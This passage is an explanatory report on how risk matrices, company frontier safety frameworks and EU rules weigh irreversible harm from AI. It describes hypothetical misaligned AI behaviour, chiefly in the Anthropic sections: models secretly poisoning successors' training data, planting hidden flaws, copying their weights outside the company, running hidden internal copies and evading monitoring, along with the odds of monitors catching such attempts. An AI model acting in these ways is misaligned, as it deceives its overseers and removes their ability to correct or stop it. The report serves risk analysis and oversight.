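# Irreversible harm and risk matrices in frontier AI safety frameworks

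## Risk scores, irreversible harm and frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will find, judge and reduce severe risks from its most capable models. These risks include models helping people make biological weapons, attacking computer networks, or escaping their developers' control. To decide which risks need action, developers and regulators draw, sometimes loosely, on methods from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. These methods rank risks mainly by probability and severity. Some harms are also irreversible, and economists, lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether such rankings give irreversibility the right weight.

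### Risk as probability and severity

In safety engineering, risk means the probability that a harm occurs combined with the severity of that harm. This definition comes from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes as the root of many international product-safety standards. Severity is the size of the harm if it happens, measured for example in deaths, money or people affected. In 1981, Stan Kaplan and John Garrick gave a fuller definition, describing a risk by a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. The scenario needs to be specific because the probability of a vaguely described event is also vague.

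The simplest way to combine the two quantities is to multiply them, which gives an expected-value score. A 1% chance of 1,000 deaths scores 10 expected deaths, the same as 10 deaths that are certain. Where numbers are hard to come by, many organisations use a risk matrix instead, a table that assigns a priority level to each pairing of a probability band with a severity band. A small invented one looks like this:

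| | Minor harm | Serious harm | Catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Likely** | Medium | High | High |
| **Possible** | Low | Medium | High |
| **Rare** | Low | Low | Medium |

Suppose one AI-assisted cyberattack would lock a national archive's files for a year, and another would destroy the only copies. An assessor could reasonably call both attacks "possible" and "serious", and both would then come out as medium. The table has no place for recovery time, meaning how long a harm lasts before people have restored what it took away. For the locked archive the recovery time is a year. For the destroyed one it is infinite. An assessor who wants the difference to show has to move the second attack up a severity band, and nothing in the table prompts that move. (Matrices have other flaws, which have a literature of their own.)

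### From identifying a risk to accepting it

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation organisation METR, dates the first frontier safety framework to September 2023 and counts twelve companies with one by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Most such efforts are still voluntary (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*), though a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of them into law.

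*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes what a complete framework would do. The developer first identifies risks and works out how each could lead to harm. For example, a model might coach someone with basic laboratory training through making a known pathogen. The developer then sets a risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity. Since nobody can measure that risk directly, the developer picks a measurable stand-in, such as the model's score on a test of laboratory problem-solving, and decides how strong the safeguards must be once the score passes a threshold. It tests the model, adds the safeguards (filters on what the model will answer, security against theft of the model) and estimates the remaining risk. The developer can proceed if that risk is low enough to meet an acceptance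 criterion. Otherwise, it should pause until it has better controls.

Real frameworks are less thorough than this. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them against 65 criteria. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The criteria are demanding for such a young field and the scoring depends on judgement, so the exact figures should not be given much weight. But every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, often because words like "severe" and "acceptable" were not defined in measurable terms. This matters here because the risk tolerance is the natural place for a developer to state whether it treats a permanent loss as worse than a repairable one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) makes the broader criticism that frontier AI safety practices often fit badly with established risk management.

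Most company frameworks are based on capability thresholds rather than printed matrices. A capability threshold is a described level of AI ability that triggers required safeguards, and METR found them in nine of the twelve policies (Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had none). Some developers also sort models into ordered risk tiers, as Microsoft does with its low, medium, high and critical levels. The question about irreversible harm still arises with both approaches, because a developer has to decide which harms are severe enough to deserve a threshold. This judgement is similar to an assessor's choice of a severity column in a matrix, but developers make it earlier and leave less record of it, so an outsider will find it harder to tell whether permanence played any part.

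### What counts as irreversible

Taken literally, "irreversible" describes every event, because time runs one way. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) gives the example of a person who plays tennis instead of working and can never get the afternoon back. But people can reverse many changes that look permanent if they are willing to pay, and even lost forests can return. Sunstein suggests that irreversibility may be a matter of degree, so one should ask how much reversal would cost. The word's meaning also varies by field. In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, Manson (2007) separates thermodynamic, medical and economic senses, and considers whether each is purely descriptive or also implies a value judgement.

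Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, judges reversibility by three variables: how long the effects last, what it costs to revoke them, and whether anything can substitute for what was lost. Whether a substitute exists depends on what people valued. Scans held elsewhere would replace a lost archive if it mattered for the information in it, but not if it mattered as a collection of original manuscripts.

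Sunstein's two conceptions of irreversibility help to separate permanent loss from loss that is merely slow or expensive to repair. The first, from environmental economics, concerns flexibility. When people do not yet know how bad a loss will be, it can be worth paying to keep a choice open until they know more. Economists call the benefit of doing so option value. Sunstein's main case is climate change, where some gases stay in the air for centuries and the eventual damage is uncertain. The second, from environmental ethics, concerns unique things. When a species dies out, people lose something they never valued in the way they value money, and no sum can replace it. Sunstein adds that unique goods are not infinitely valuable, since people regularly accept trade-offs involving them.

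If a flooded district takes ten years and several billion dollars to rebuild, the cost of rebuilding is a fair first measure of the loss, but a person's death has no such measure. The flexibility conception can apply to both cases, because a loss that is only very expensive to reverse also narrows what people can do later. The uniqueness conception applies only to the death. Some cases fall in between. Sunstein's *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) includes among irreparable losses those where people can do something to restore the earlier state but not enough, or where outsiders cannot tell whether it was enough. The leak of someone's intimate records might be such a loss, even if the person is compensated.

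Whether a harm counts as irreversible can depend on the timescale chosen. The IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, calls a changed state irreversible on a given timescale if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the timescale of interest. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, found two influential climate studies that use a "political" horizon of under 100 years and an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. A harm with a recovery time of 300 years is irreversible on the political horizon but reversible on the ethical one. Buhr and colleagues call this the relative sense of the word, and contrast it with a categorical sense for events such as extinction, which cannot be reversed on any horizon. Of the 91 environmental studies they examined in which the idea played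 a substantive role, 74.7% did not define it. They recommend that researchers state the timescale and whose interest it reflects.

Whether a harm is irreversible can depend on whose interests are counted. If a hospital's patient records leak, the hospital may pay a fine and recover within a year, while the patients never regain their privacy. Almost every harm is irreversible for someone, so calling a harm irreversible does little to distinguish it from others. A usable definition covers harm that nobody can undo, or that people can undo only with extraordinary expense or effort or over a very long time, and requires a statement of what they lose, who loses it and over what period.

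*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) does not count severe disruption as permanent loss if human existence, enough of civilisation's capacity and meaningful human agency can survive or recover. Anyone who claims that a loss would be permanent therefore needs to explain why the realistic routes to recovery would stay closed. For losses that result from a catastrophe, the paper multiplies the probability of the catastrophe by the probability that it proves permanent. Looking only at the second factor can be misleading, because it can rise while the overall chance of permanent loss falls. Suppose 100 of 1,000 possible futures contain an AI catastrophe, and 10 of those catastrophes are permanent. A new safeguard cuts the catastrophes to 40 and the permanent ones to 8. The share of catastrophes that are permanent doubles from 10% to 20%, but the chance of permanent loss falls from 1% to 0.8%.

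### Irrevocable decisions

An irrevocable decision is one that nobody can take back, whether or not it leads to harm. Verbruggen's title distinguishes between whether an action is revocable and whether its effects are reversible. In AI, the standard example of an irrevocable decision is publishing model weights, the numbers that store what a model learned in training. Once strangers have downloaded copies, the developer cannot recall them. If the model is weak, this irrevocable decision may never cause any harm. A revocable decision can also cause irreversible harm. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off within the hour, but doing so cannot undo a death the model has already helped someone cause.

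An irreversible action need not be physical. *Metis AI* (Li, 2026) lists a judge publishing a sentence, a content moderator removing a post during a political crisis, and a single keystroke executing a $500 million trade.

Law has a version of the same distinction. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to discuss "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources", a phrase that concerns decisions more than damage. Sunstein recounts an argument Stephen Breyer made about this Act as an appeals judge, that officials are less likely to tear down a nearly completed project than one they have just started. A decision can therefore become hard to reverse in practice while it remains formally revocable. An AI model could well become hard to withdraw in this way once thousands of businesses have built products on it, even if its developer keeps the legal and technical power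 to do so.

### Why irreversibility might matter

The plainest reason irreversibility matters is that the harm lasts longer. If researchers lose $10 million worth of use for each year the archive is unavailable, the attack that locks it for a year costs them $10 million, while the attack that destroys it costs them $10 million every year indefinitely.

Another reason is that an irreversible loss removes later choices. If the archive is destroyed, people who learn next year that it held something important can't consult it. Sunstein quotes the economist Anthony Fisher on when this gives the reversible alternative added value: the costs and benefits are uncertain, time is likely to reduce the uncertainty, and at least one of the alternatives is irreversible. This reason is about decisions as much as harms, and it would apply even if the feared harm never came.

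The last reason concerns learning from mistakes. Aviation and nuclear power became safer partly by studying their accidents, and Stelling and colleagues argue that AI harms which are irreversible or global in scale could remove that feedback. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) applies the point to existential catastrophe, after which humanity could not go back and build better safeguards. The argument is sound for that case but does not extend to irreversible harm in general. Every death in a plane crash is irreversible, yet investigators still learned from those crashes. A loss prevents learning when it is so large that nobody is left able to apply the lesson, so this reason covers only a small part of irreversible harms.

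The opposing view is that irreversibility is not separate from severity. Sunstein describes this view with some sympathy, writing that on the everyday reading, the permanence of a harm is "an aspect of seriousness". Pollution that kills 200 people is worse than pollution that makes 200 people ill, and a good severity estimate reflects that without any special rule. Losing a wisdom tooth is also permanent, but it is too minor to need a policy. On this view, an assessor who has counted every person affected and every year of loss has already counted irreversibility, and adding a premium for it would count it twice.

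This seems right, at least in principle, as a reply to the argument from duration. It is weaker against the argument from lost choices, because the value of waiting depends on what people may learn in the meantime, which an estimate of the harm's severity does not include. Sunstein accepts this and defends option value as a distinct idea. An earlier Sunstein article, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), treats irreversible harm and catastrophic harm as separate grounds for precaution. In theory, the severity estimate could include the harm from later accidents that the lost lessons would have prevented, though that is hard to estimate.

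A single severity score, even a complete one, also gives an assessor too little information to choose safeguards, because two risks with the same score may need different ones. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models the harm an AI agent may do as having reversible and irreversible parts. It considers three controls: reviewing the agent's actions to catch harmful ones, undoing damage afterwards, and removing the agent's ability to do the damage. It finds that the first two cannot substitute for the third when the harm is irreversible.

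Concern for irreversibility can be a reason for or against a precaution. Sunstein observes that irreversible losses are often possible whichever option is chosen. Cutting fossil fuels, for example, may mean more nuclear power, which has lasting risks of its own, and money spent on new equipment can't be recovered. Similarly, if a developer holds back an AI model that would have sped up the search for a drug, the deaths of patients during the delay are also an irreversible loss.

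## How AI companies' frameworks treat irreversible harm

A developer can consider irreversibility when it chooses which risks to manage, when it sets the thresholds that trigger safeguards, and when it decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to proceed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all mention irreversibility, or something close to it, at one of the first two stages, but none of them names it in the test for proceeding. None of them includes a risk matrix either, so readers have to infer how the frameworks treat permanent harm from definitions, thresholds and lists of evidence.

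### How OpenAI chooses risks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals only with "severe harm", by which OpenAI means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI gives an area of AI capability its closest attention if the risk from it meets five criteria:

1. **Plausible.** OpenAI can identify a causal route from the capability to a severe harm.
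2. **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe.** The harm could reach the scale just described.
4. **Net new.** Without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker, using tools such as those of 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** Once the outcome has happened, people feel the severe harm immediately, or the harm is inevitable because no feasible measure would remedy it.

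In OpenAI's judgement three areas qualify: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability of AI to speed up AI research.

The fifth criterion is where irreversibility comes in, and the "or" matters a great deal. Crossing speed with remedy gives four kinds of harm (the examples are invented):

| | People can remedy it | People cannot remedy it |
|---|---|---|
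| **Felt at once** | Qualifies: a cyberattack stops bank payments for a month | Qualifies: a chemical attack kills thousands in a day |
| **Felt slowly** | Fails: fraud drains savings over several years and the state repays the victims | Qualifies: an untreatable infection spreads for months before anyone falls ill |

The criterion excludes only harms that are both slow and remediable. A risk can qualify without being irreversible, as the bank example does. It treats a risk that is both sudden and beyond remedy the same as one that is only sudden.

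The criterion works reasonably well as a way to sort risks by whether they need prevention before release. If a harm builds slowly and people can repair it, the developer can release the model, watch what happens and correct mistakes. If a harm is sudden, irreparable or both, a response after the event comes too late to prevent severe harm, so the safeguards have to be in place first. However, OpenAI can't use the criterion to decide which of the qualifying risks deserves more protection.

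OpenAI calls a harm "irremediable" if nobody has a feasible way to remedy it, even if the harm would eventually end by itself. Suppose an attack puts a chemical in a city's water supply that no one can filter out but that breaks down after two years. The harm would be irremediable in OpenAI's sense because no measure would shorten it. OpenAI's criterion does not include recovery time, so it would treat the poisoned water and the extinction of a species alike.

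The severity criterion also captures some irreversible harm. A risk can meet it because it could kill thousands of people, and those deaths would be irreversible regardless of the fifth criterion. But the severity criterion sets a single threshold and does not distinguish between harms above it. An attack that kills 5,000 people, a catastrophe that ends humanity, and a purely financial loss that an economy recovers from within a decade all meet it.

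The clearest case of OpenAI using irremediability as a criterion for its list came in 2025, when it made self-improvement a category of its own. It did so partly because the risk is "potentially irremediable": AI capabilities might accelerate in ways that are hard to track, with severe consequences that are hard to predict.

It also dropped persuasion, which an earlier version had covered. OpenAI explained that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It did not say which criterion they fail. The same sentence refers to the definition of severe harm, which suggests that they failed on the size of the harm rather than its speed or permanence. Persuasion is still a hard case for the fifth criterion. If an AI-run influence campaign swings a referendum on leaving a treaty, citizens feel the effects over years, and a later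 vote can restore the old arrangement only if the other countries agree. Whether that is beyond remedy is a matter of judgment, and OpenAI published no reasoning about it.

OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological risk from the tracked list to a list of research topics, reasoning that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It still trains its models to refuse requests related to these risks and tests the refusals. But a risk must meet all five criteria to be tracked, so an extremely severe and wholly irreversible risk can be left off the list because there is no good test for it.

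### When OpenAI stops, and when it goes ahead

OpenAI's framework sets two capability thresholds for each tracked area. A model reaches "High" when it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by giving people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. It reaches "Critical" when it creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent, such as enabling an expert to develop a novel pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones. Neither threshold is explicitly based on whether the harm is permanent, though OpenAI comes close to discussing recovery when it warns of millions of deaths with "few available societal safeguards" in its description of the Critical biological risk.

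OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In all three areas, it commits to "halt further development" at that level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This rule, the strictest in the document, applies when a model reaches the Critical level of ability and OpenAI has not yet specified those safeguards and controls, so it would stop work even on a model whose worst effects were repairable.

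OpenAI gives two signs that self-improvement has reached the Critical level. The first is a research agent that outperforms humans, and the second is a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI calls the second sign a lagging indicator. If nobody can remedy the harm once it has happened, a halt that follows several months of observed acceleration would come late, so the protection depends mostly on the first sign.

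OpenAI's leadership decides whether to go ahead, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group. The group assesses whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It considers the model's capability, the risks described in the threat model, the strength of the safeguards and the risk already present from other companies' models, but the list does not include reversibility. OpenAI also sets no special test for publishing a model's weights, although publication is irrevocable. It treats this as one of several changes that call for a fresh assessment, alongside letting customers fine-tune the model, which it could later stop allowing. OpenAI does say that testers should fine-tune a model themselves if its weights are going to be public, since attackers would do the same, but it does not change how much remaining risk it will accept.

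OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document written to meet Californian and European rules, exists alongside the older policy and has a much lower threshold for harm. It covers risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, whereas the older policy refers to thousands of casualties and hundreds of billions of dollars. It also covers harmful manipulation, which is closely related to the persuasion risk that OpenAI had dropped, but OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and sets no tiers for it.

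OpenAI does not use the word "irremediable" again when it explains which risks it will accept. It weighs the risk that remains, in light of the safeguards, by "the scale and probability of harm", which are the two axes of a risk matrix. Two incidents in which a model escapes its operators' control could be equally likely and do equal damage in the first week, but the operators might shut the model down on the eighth day in one and never manage to in the other. OpenAI's test separates the two only if "scale" includes what happens after the first week, and OpenAI does not define the word. OpenAI has added a safety margin by treating models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. This guards against underestimating a model's ability, but it applies equally to repairable and permanent harm.

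### Anthropic's sabotage threshold

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, covers catastrophic risks such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. It sets four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for the automation of research, and one for misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions. Only this last threshold mentions irreversibility. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that are capable enough, acting alone and in secret, to commit sabotage "leading to irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe".

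Anthropic's main near-term concern is that AI used inside AI companies could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence staff use to judge whether those successors are safe. If a model secretly adds training data that teaches the next model to hide dangerous behaviour, no one need be hurt at the time. The harm is an irreversible increase in the chance of a disaster years later, which may never happen.

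This explains a phrase that looks odd at first. Among the evidence a developer should produce, Anthropic lists tests showing that its models cannot carry out "irreversible (which would generally mean unnoticed) sabotage". Staff who discover tampered data can usually throw it out and train the model again, which brings the odds back down. If they never discover it, the odds stay up. With p₀ as the chance of catastrophe before the sabotage, p₁ as the chance after it, and d as the probability that staff find and repair the damage in time, the lasting rise in risk is on average

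(1 − d) × (p₁ − p₀).

When sabotage raises the chance of a catastrophe, whether the increase is permanent depends mostly on how good the monitoring is. Suppose sabotage raises the chance from 1% to 3%. The lasting increase averages 0.2 percentage points if staff have a 90% chance of catching the sabotage in time, and the full 2 points if they have no chance of catching it.

Equating irreversible harm with unnoticed harm is wrong in some cases, as the word "generally" implies. Staff may notice immediately that a model has copied its own weights to computers outside the company and still be unable to get the copies back. A hidden flaw in a program may go unnoticed for three years and still be easy to remove, provided that nobody has used it. A developer that read the parenthesis as a definition would look hard for secret sabotage and could neglect sabotage that is visible but can't be stopped.

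The rule is also less binding than its wording suggests. Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that its AI will not commit such sabotage. It expects to meet this standard itself but does not promise to. In the policy, it instead promises to report on its models' abilities, its monitoring and the overall level of risk.

### Anthropic's weighing of risks and benefits

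Those reports contain the closest thing Anthropic has to an acceptance criterion. For each threat, the company estimates the risk that remains after its safeguards and discusses whether the model has crossed the relevant threshold. It then assesses the overall risk and explains whether and why the benefits justify it. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Anthropic publishes the reasoning with some redactions.

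This procedure gives decision-makers no rule for weighing a permanent harm against a benefit. They could require an enormous benefit before accepting any chance of permanent harm, or treat it like any other harm of the same size, and comply with the policy either way. The policy's first version was stricter in form and worked more like an absolute limit. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace of development and the world may end up less safe.

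Anthropic still makes some conditional promises to delay, which concern "highly capable" models, those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs. Both promises depend on what competitors are doing, not on whether the feared harm is reversible. Anthropic also keeps the freedom to pause in other circumstances. It used that freedom in November 2026, when its chief executive announced a delay to the training of its next model in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

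Anthropic may already have reached the threshold behind these promises. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Five days after the review came out, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

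### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, applies the sabotage threshold and goes further than the company's policy by making separate arguments about "reversible threats" and "irreversible threats" from misaligned AI. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, explains both arguments.

Anthropic considers eight ways a misaligned model could raise the risk of catastrophe, including doing poor work on safety research, planting hidden flaws in code, poisoning the training data of later models and influencing government decisions. For most reversible threats, Anthropic argues that a model trying to do harm would probably try many times, and that many of those attempts would take place where the company is monitoring. The monitoring would probably catch at least one, and staff could then deal with the problem.

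In this argument, repeated attempts help the defender when the damage can be repaired. Suppose monitoring has a 30% chance of catching any single attempt, and attempts are independent. Over ten attempts, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If everything the model did can be repaired, one catch may be enough. But if a single missed attempt does permanent damage, staff can prevent that damage only by catching the first attempt, and the chance of that is 30%.

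So the irreversible threats do need an argument of their own. Anthropic expects them to take one of two routes: the model copies itself to outside computers and runs there, or it keeps a hidden copy of itself running inside the company. It argues that it would probably stop either before harm resulted. (The hidden copy fits the policy's idea that irreversible means unnoticed, since staff who find it can switch it off. The escaped copy does not.)

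Irreversibility changes the analysis more clearly in this document than in any of the others, but it does not change the standard. Anthropic concludes that catastrophic harm "is likely to be mitigated" for both the reversible and the irreversible threats. A developer that gave extra weight to permanence would presumably want "very likely" for the irreversible ones.

Both arguments depend on a further claim, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be able to evade its oversight in secret. The LessWrong commentary considers this the most important claim in the report. If it is wrong, the absence of observed sabotage is poor evidence that none has occurred. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report (2026)*, a security blogger's reading of the document, notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests, which had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The gap concerned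 chemical and biological weapons, not sabotage, but Anthropic's failure to notice it gives some reason for caution. A later patch also cannot undo any help a model has already given with a weapon. According to the same reading, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating as outside reviewers for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version made them think that the company's monitoring was weaker than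 the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions.

If METR is right that current models can't carry out serious sabotage, they can't carry out irreversible sabotage either, and the arguments about detection and repair have hardly been needed yet. That protection weakens as models improve, and it is getting harder to verify. In February, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its policy changelog that ruling out an earlier threshold for automated research required more subjective assessments than it would like. Once models are capable of serious sabotage, safety depends on monitoring, and a monitoring failure may not be discovered until irreversible harm has occurred.

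### Google on speed, defence and lasting effects

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, which covers Google DeepMind's models, has two levels of threshold. Critical Capability Levels mark abilities that could lead to "severe" harm if Google did nothing about them, and the newer Tracked Capability Levels mark those that could lead to "significant" but not severe harm. Google gives no number of deaths or amount of damage in dollars for either term, and the framework has no criterion for reversibility.

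Google does raise related ideas when it explains how well it should guard each model's weights. It uses a scale of security levels from the research organisation RAND, on which higher levels protect against more capable thieves. Stolen weights, like published ones, cannot be recalled, so Google in effect considers how well the rest of the world would cope after a theft.

For cyberattack abilities, Google reasons that automated defences and social adaptation could follow a leak, so security above the level it calls "2+" is probably not worth the harm to innovation. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it says defences against some threats are hard to build, so a leak could be very damaging. It still recommends level 2+, because the attackers who would gain most from such a model are unlikely to be skilled enough to steal it. For manipulation, Google argues against burdensome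 security because the harm has "lower velocity" and society can defend itself.

The speed of a harm and the defences against it both affect how much people can still do after a leak, and speed was also half of OpenAI's fifth criterion. But slow harm can still be irreversible. If manipulation wears away trust in elections over ten years, a society has plenty of time to respond but may still fail to rebuild that trust. Google's argument holds only if the harm is slow and the defences work, and the second condition is less certain. Google itself describes its work on manipulation as exploratory.

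Google mentions lasting effects once, when it writes that the theft of a model that had substantially accelerated AI research might leave society less able to adapt to and govern powerful AI, with effects "that may have long-lasting consequences". It recommends security level 3 for such a model. For a model that could fully automate the work of its AI researchers, it recommends level 4, even if this substantially hinders innovation, because such a model could quickly lead to systems that nobody can defend against. The strictest security therefore applies to the models whose theft would be hardest to recover from. This doesn't show that Google weighs duration itself, since these are also the most powerful models it describes.

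None of this applies to the decision to proceed. Google accepts the remaining risk if it judges that safeguards have reduced it to an acceptable level. Its considerations include how well the safeguards work, how widely the model will be available, what other public models can do, and how frequent and severe related events have been. Past events are a poor guide to irreversible catastrophe. The absence of pandemics caused with AI's help could mean that the risk is tiny, or only that the first one hasn't happened yet. The historical record is much more informative for smaller, repeated harms such as fraud.

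Google may also accept less security than its levels call for if it judges that the benefits of openly releasing a model's weights outweigh the risks. Such a release cannot be undone, yet Google applies an ordinary comparison of risks and benefits, with no extra margin in case the comparison is wrong. Google can improve other safeguards after release as it learns from incidents and updates its assessments, but it cannot add a filter to copies of the weights that other people already hold.

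### Measuring risk against competitors' models

All three companies let competitors' conduct affect how much risk they accept. Google reasons that if other public models are equally capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little danger. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It must announce that it is doing so, remain more protective than the competitor, and not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic must publish additional analysis and get approval from its board and an oversight trust when a comparison with competitors plays a major part in its decision.

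This makes sense, because withholding a model does little good if people can get the same help elsewhere. But small additions accumulate. Suppose five developers each release a model with an independent 1% chance of causing an unrecoverable catastrophe. The fifth can truthfully say that the other four already impose a risk of about 3.9% and that its own model adds less than a percentage point, but the total is still 4.9%. If society could survive the catastrophe and learn from it, the first disaster would lead the remaining developers to tighten their safeguards. An unrecoverable catastrophe allows no such correction, so the developers would have to control the total risk in advance, which they can't do by each comparing itself with its competitors.

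### Other developers

OpenAI notes that its five criteria drew partly on Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025. Meta had already used the test "instantaneous or irremediable" to choose which catastrophic outcomes to consider. As in OpenAI's criteria, the "or" means that an instantaneous outcome can meet the test even if it can be remedied. Meta's description of a catastrophic outcome also refers to potentially irreversible impacts, which treats irreversibility as typical of catastrophe but not required.

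Microsoft's framework rates what a model can do on four levels, from low to critical. Of the companies' scales, this one looks most like the rows of a risk matrix, but it has no separate scale for probability. Amazon uses capability thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. xAI's August 2025 framework contains unusually concrete numbers, such as a requirement that its models answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons. Compliance with that limit is easy to check, but an answer that leads to a failed experiment counts the same as one that leads to an epidemic.

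In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with frameworks, none of them Chinese. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed research institute that builds its own models, published a framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. It sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning. As with the American frameworks, these lines give extra protection against permanent harm only if permanence is a factor in setting them.

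Stelling and colleagues' evaluation of the twelve frameworks gives some sense of how typical these gaps are. They took their criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries and grouped them under four headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would still have scored only about half marks. So a developer could not get a complete method for handling irreversible harm, or any other kind, by copying its peers. The scores predate Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026 and Google's revision of April 2026, and may not hold for the current versions.

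| Company | Stage | Role given to irreversibility |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Choice of risks | One of two ways to meet the fifth criterion; speed is the other |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thresholds and halting | None stated; the Critical level depends on a new kind of danger |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Accepting remaining risk | None stated; OpenAI weighs scale and probability |
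| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Threshold for misaligned AI | Part of the definition, applied to a lasting rise in the odds of catastrophe |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Accepting remaining risk | None stated; Anthropic weighs risks against benefits |
| Anthropic, August 2026 Risk Report | Analysis of misalignment | A separate argument for irreversible threats, held to the same standard |
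| Google | Security levels | Indirect, through speed, available defences and long-lasting effects |
| Google | Accepting remaining risk | None stated; Google may release weights if benefits outweigh risks |
| Meta | Choice of risks | The same either-or test as OpenAI's |
| Microsoft, Amazon, xAI | Thresholds | No separate test; thresholds describe abilities or test results |

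## How laws and government risk tiers treat irreversible harm

Two hypothetical attacks make it easier to compare the official rules. In both, criminals deploy an AI agent that, without supervision, breaks into a coastal waterworks' control system and wrecks the pumps that keep seawater out of the aquifer, the underground layer of rock that holds the city's fresh water. Engineers flush out the salt within a year of the first attack, but after the second it spreads too far and the city loses the aquifer permanently. Each attack causes $2 billion in property damage in the first year and kills nobody. A rule that gives weight to permanence should treat the second attack as worse.

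### The EU Code of Practice

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced models (Future of Life Institute, *Safety & Security Chapter*). The experts who led the drafting assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them, for example by recalling a model, since 2 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Signing the Code does not prove that a company complies with the Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, describes such codes as having "limited legal effect".

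The Code defines irreversibility more clearly than any of the company frameworks do. A risk is "difficult or impossible to reverse" if it creates changes that are permanent or that take "extraordinary effort, resources, or time to remediate". This is one of six "contributing characteristics" that companies consider when deciding which risks are systemic. Others include how fast the harm happens and whether it can set off chain reactions. The three "essential" characteristics do not include irreversibility. They require that a risk be specific to the most advanced AI capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale.

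Every company's list automatically includes four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Irreversibility can therefore affect the list only when a company is considering another risk, such as damage to the environment. The waterworks attacks are cyberattacks on a critical system, so a company has to assess that kind of risk no matter how long the salt remains.

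The table follows the two attacks through the rest of the process, for a company that does the least the wording allows.

| Step | What the company produces | First attack (aquifer recovers) | Second attack (aquifer never recovers) |
|---|---|---|---|
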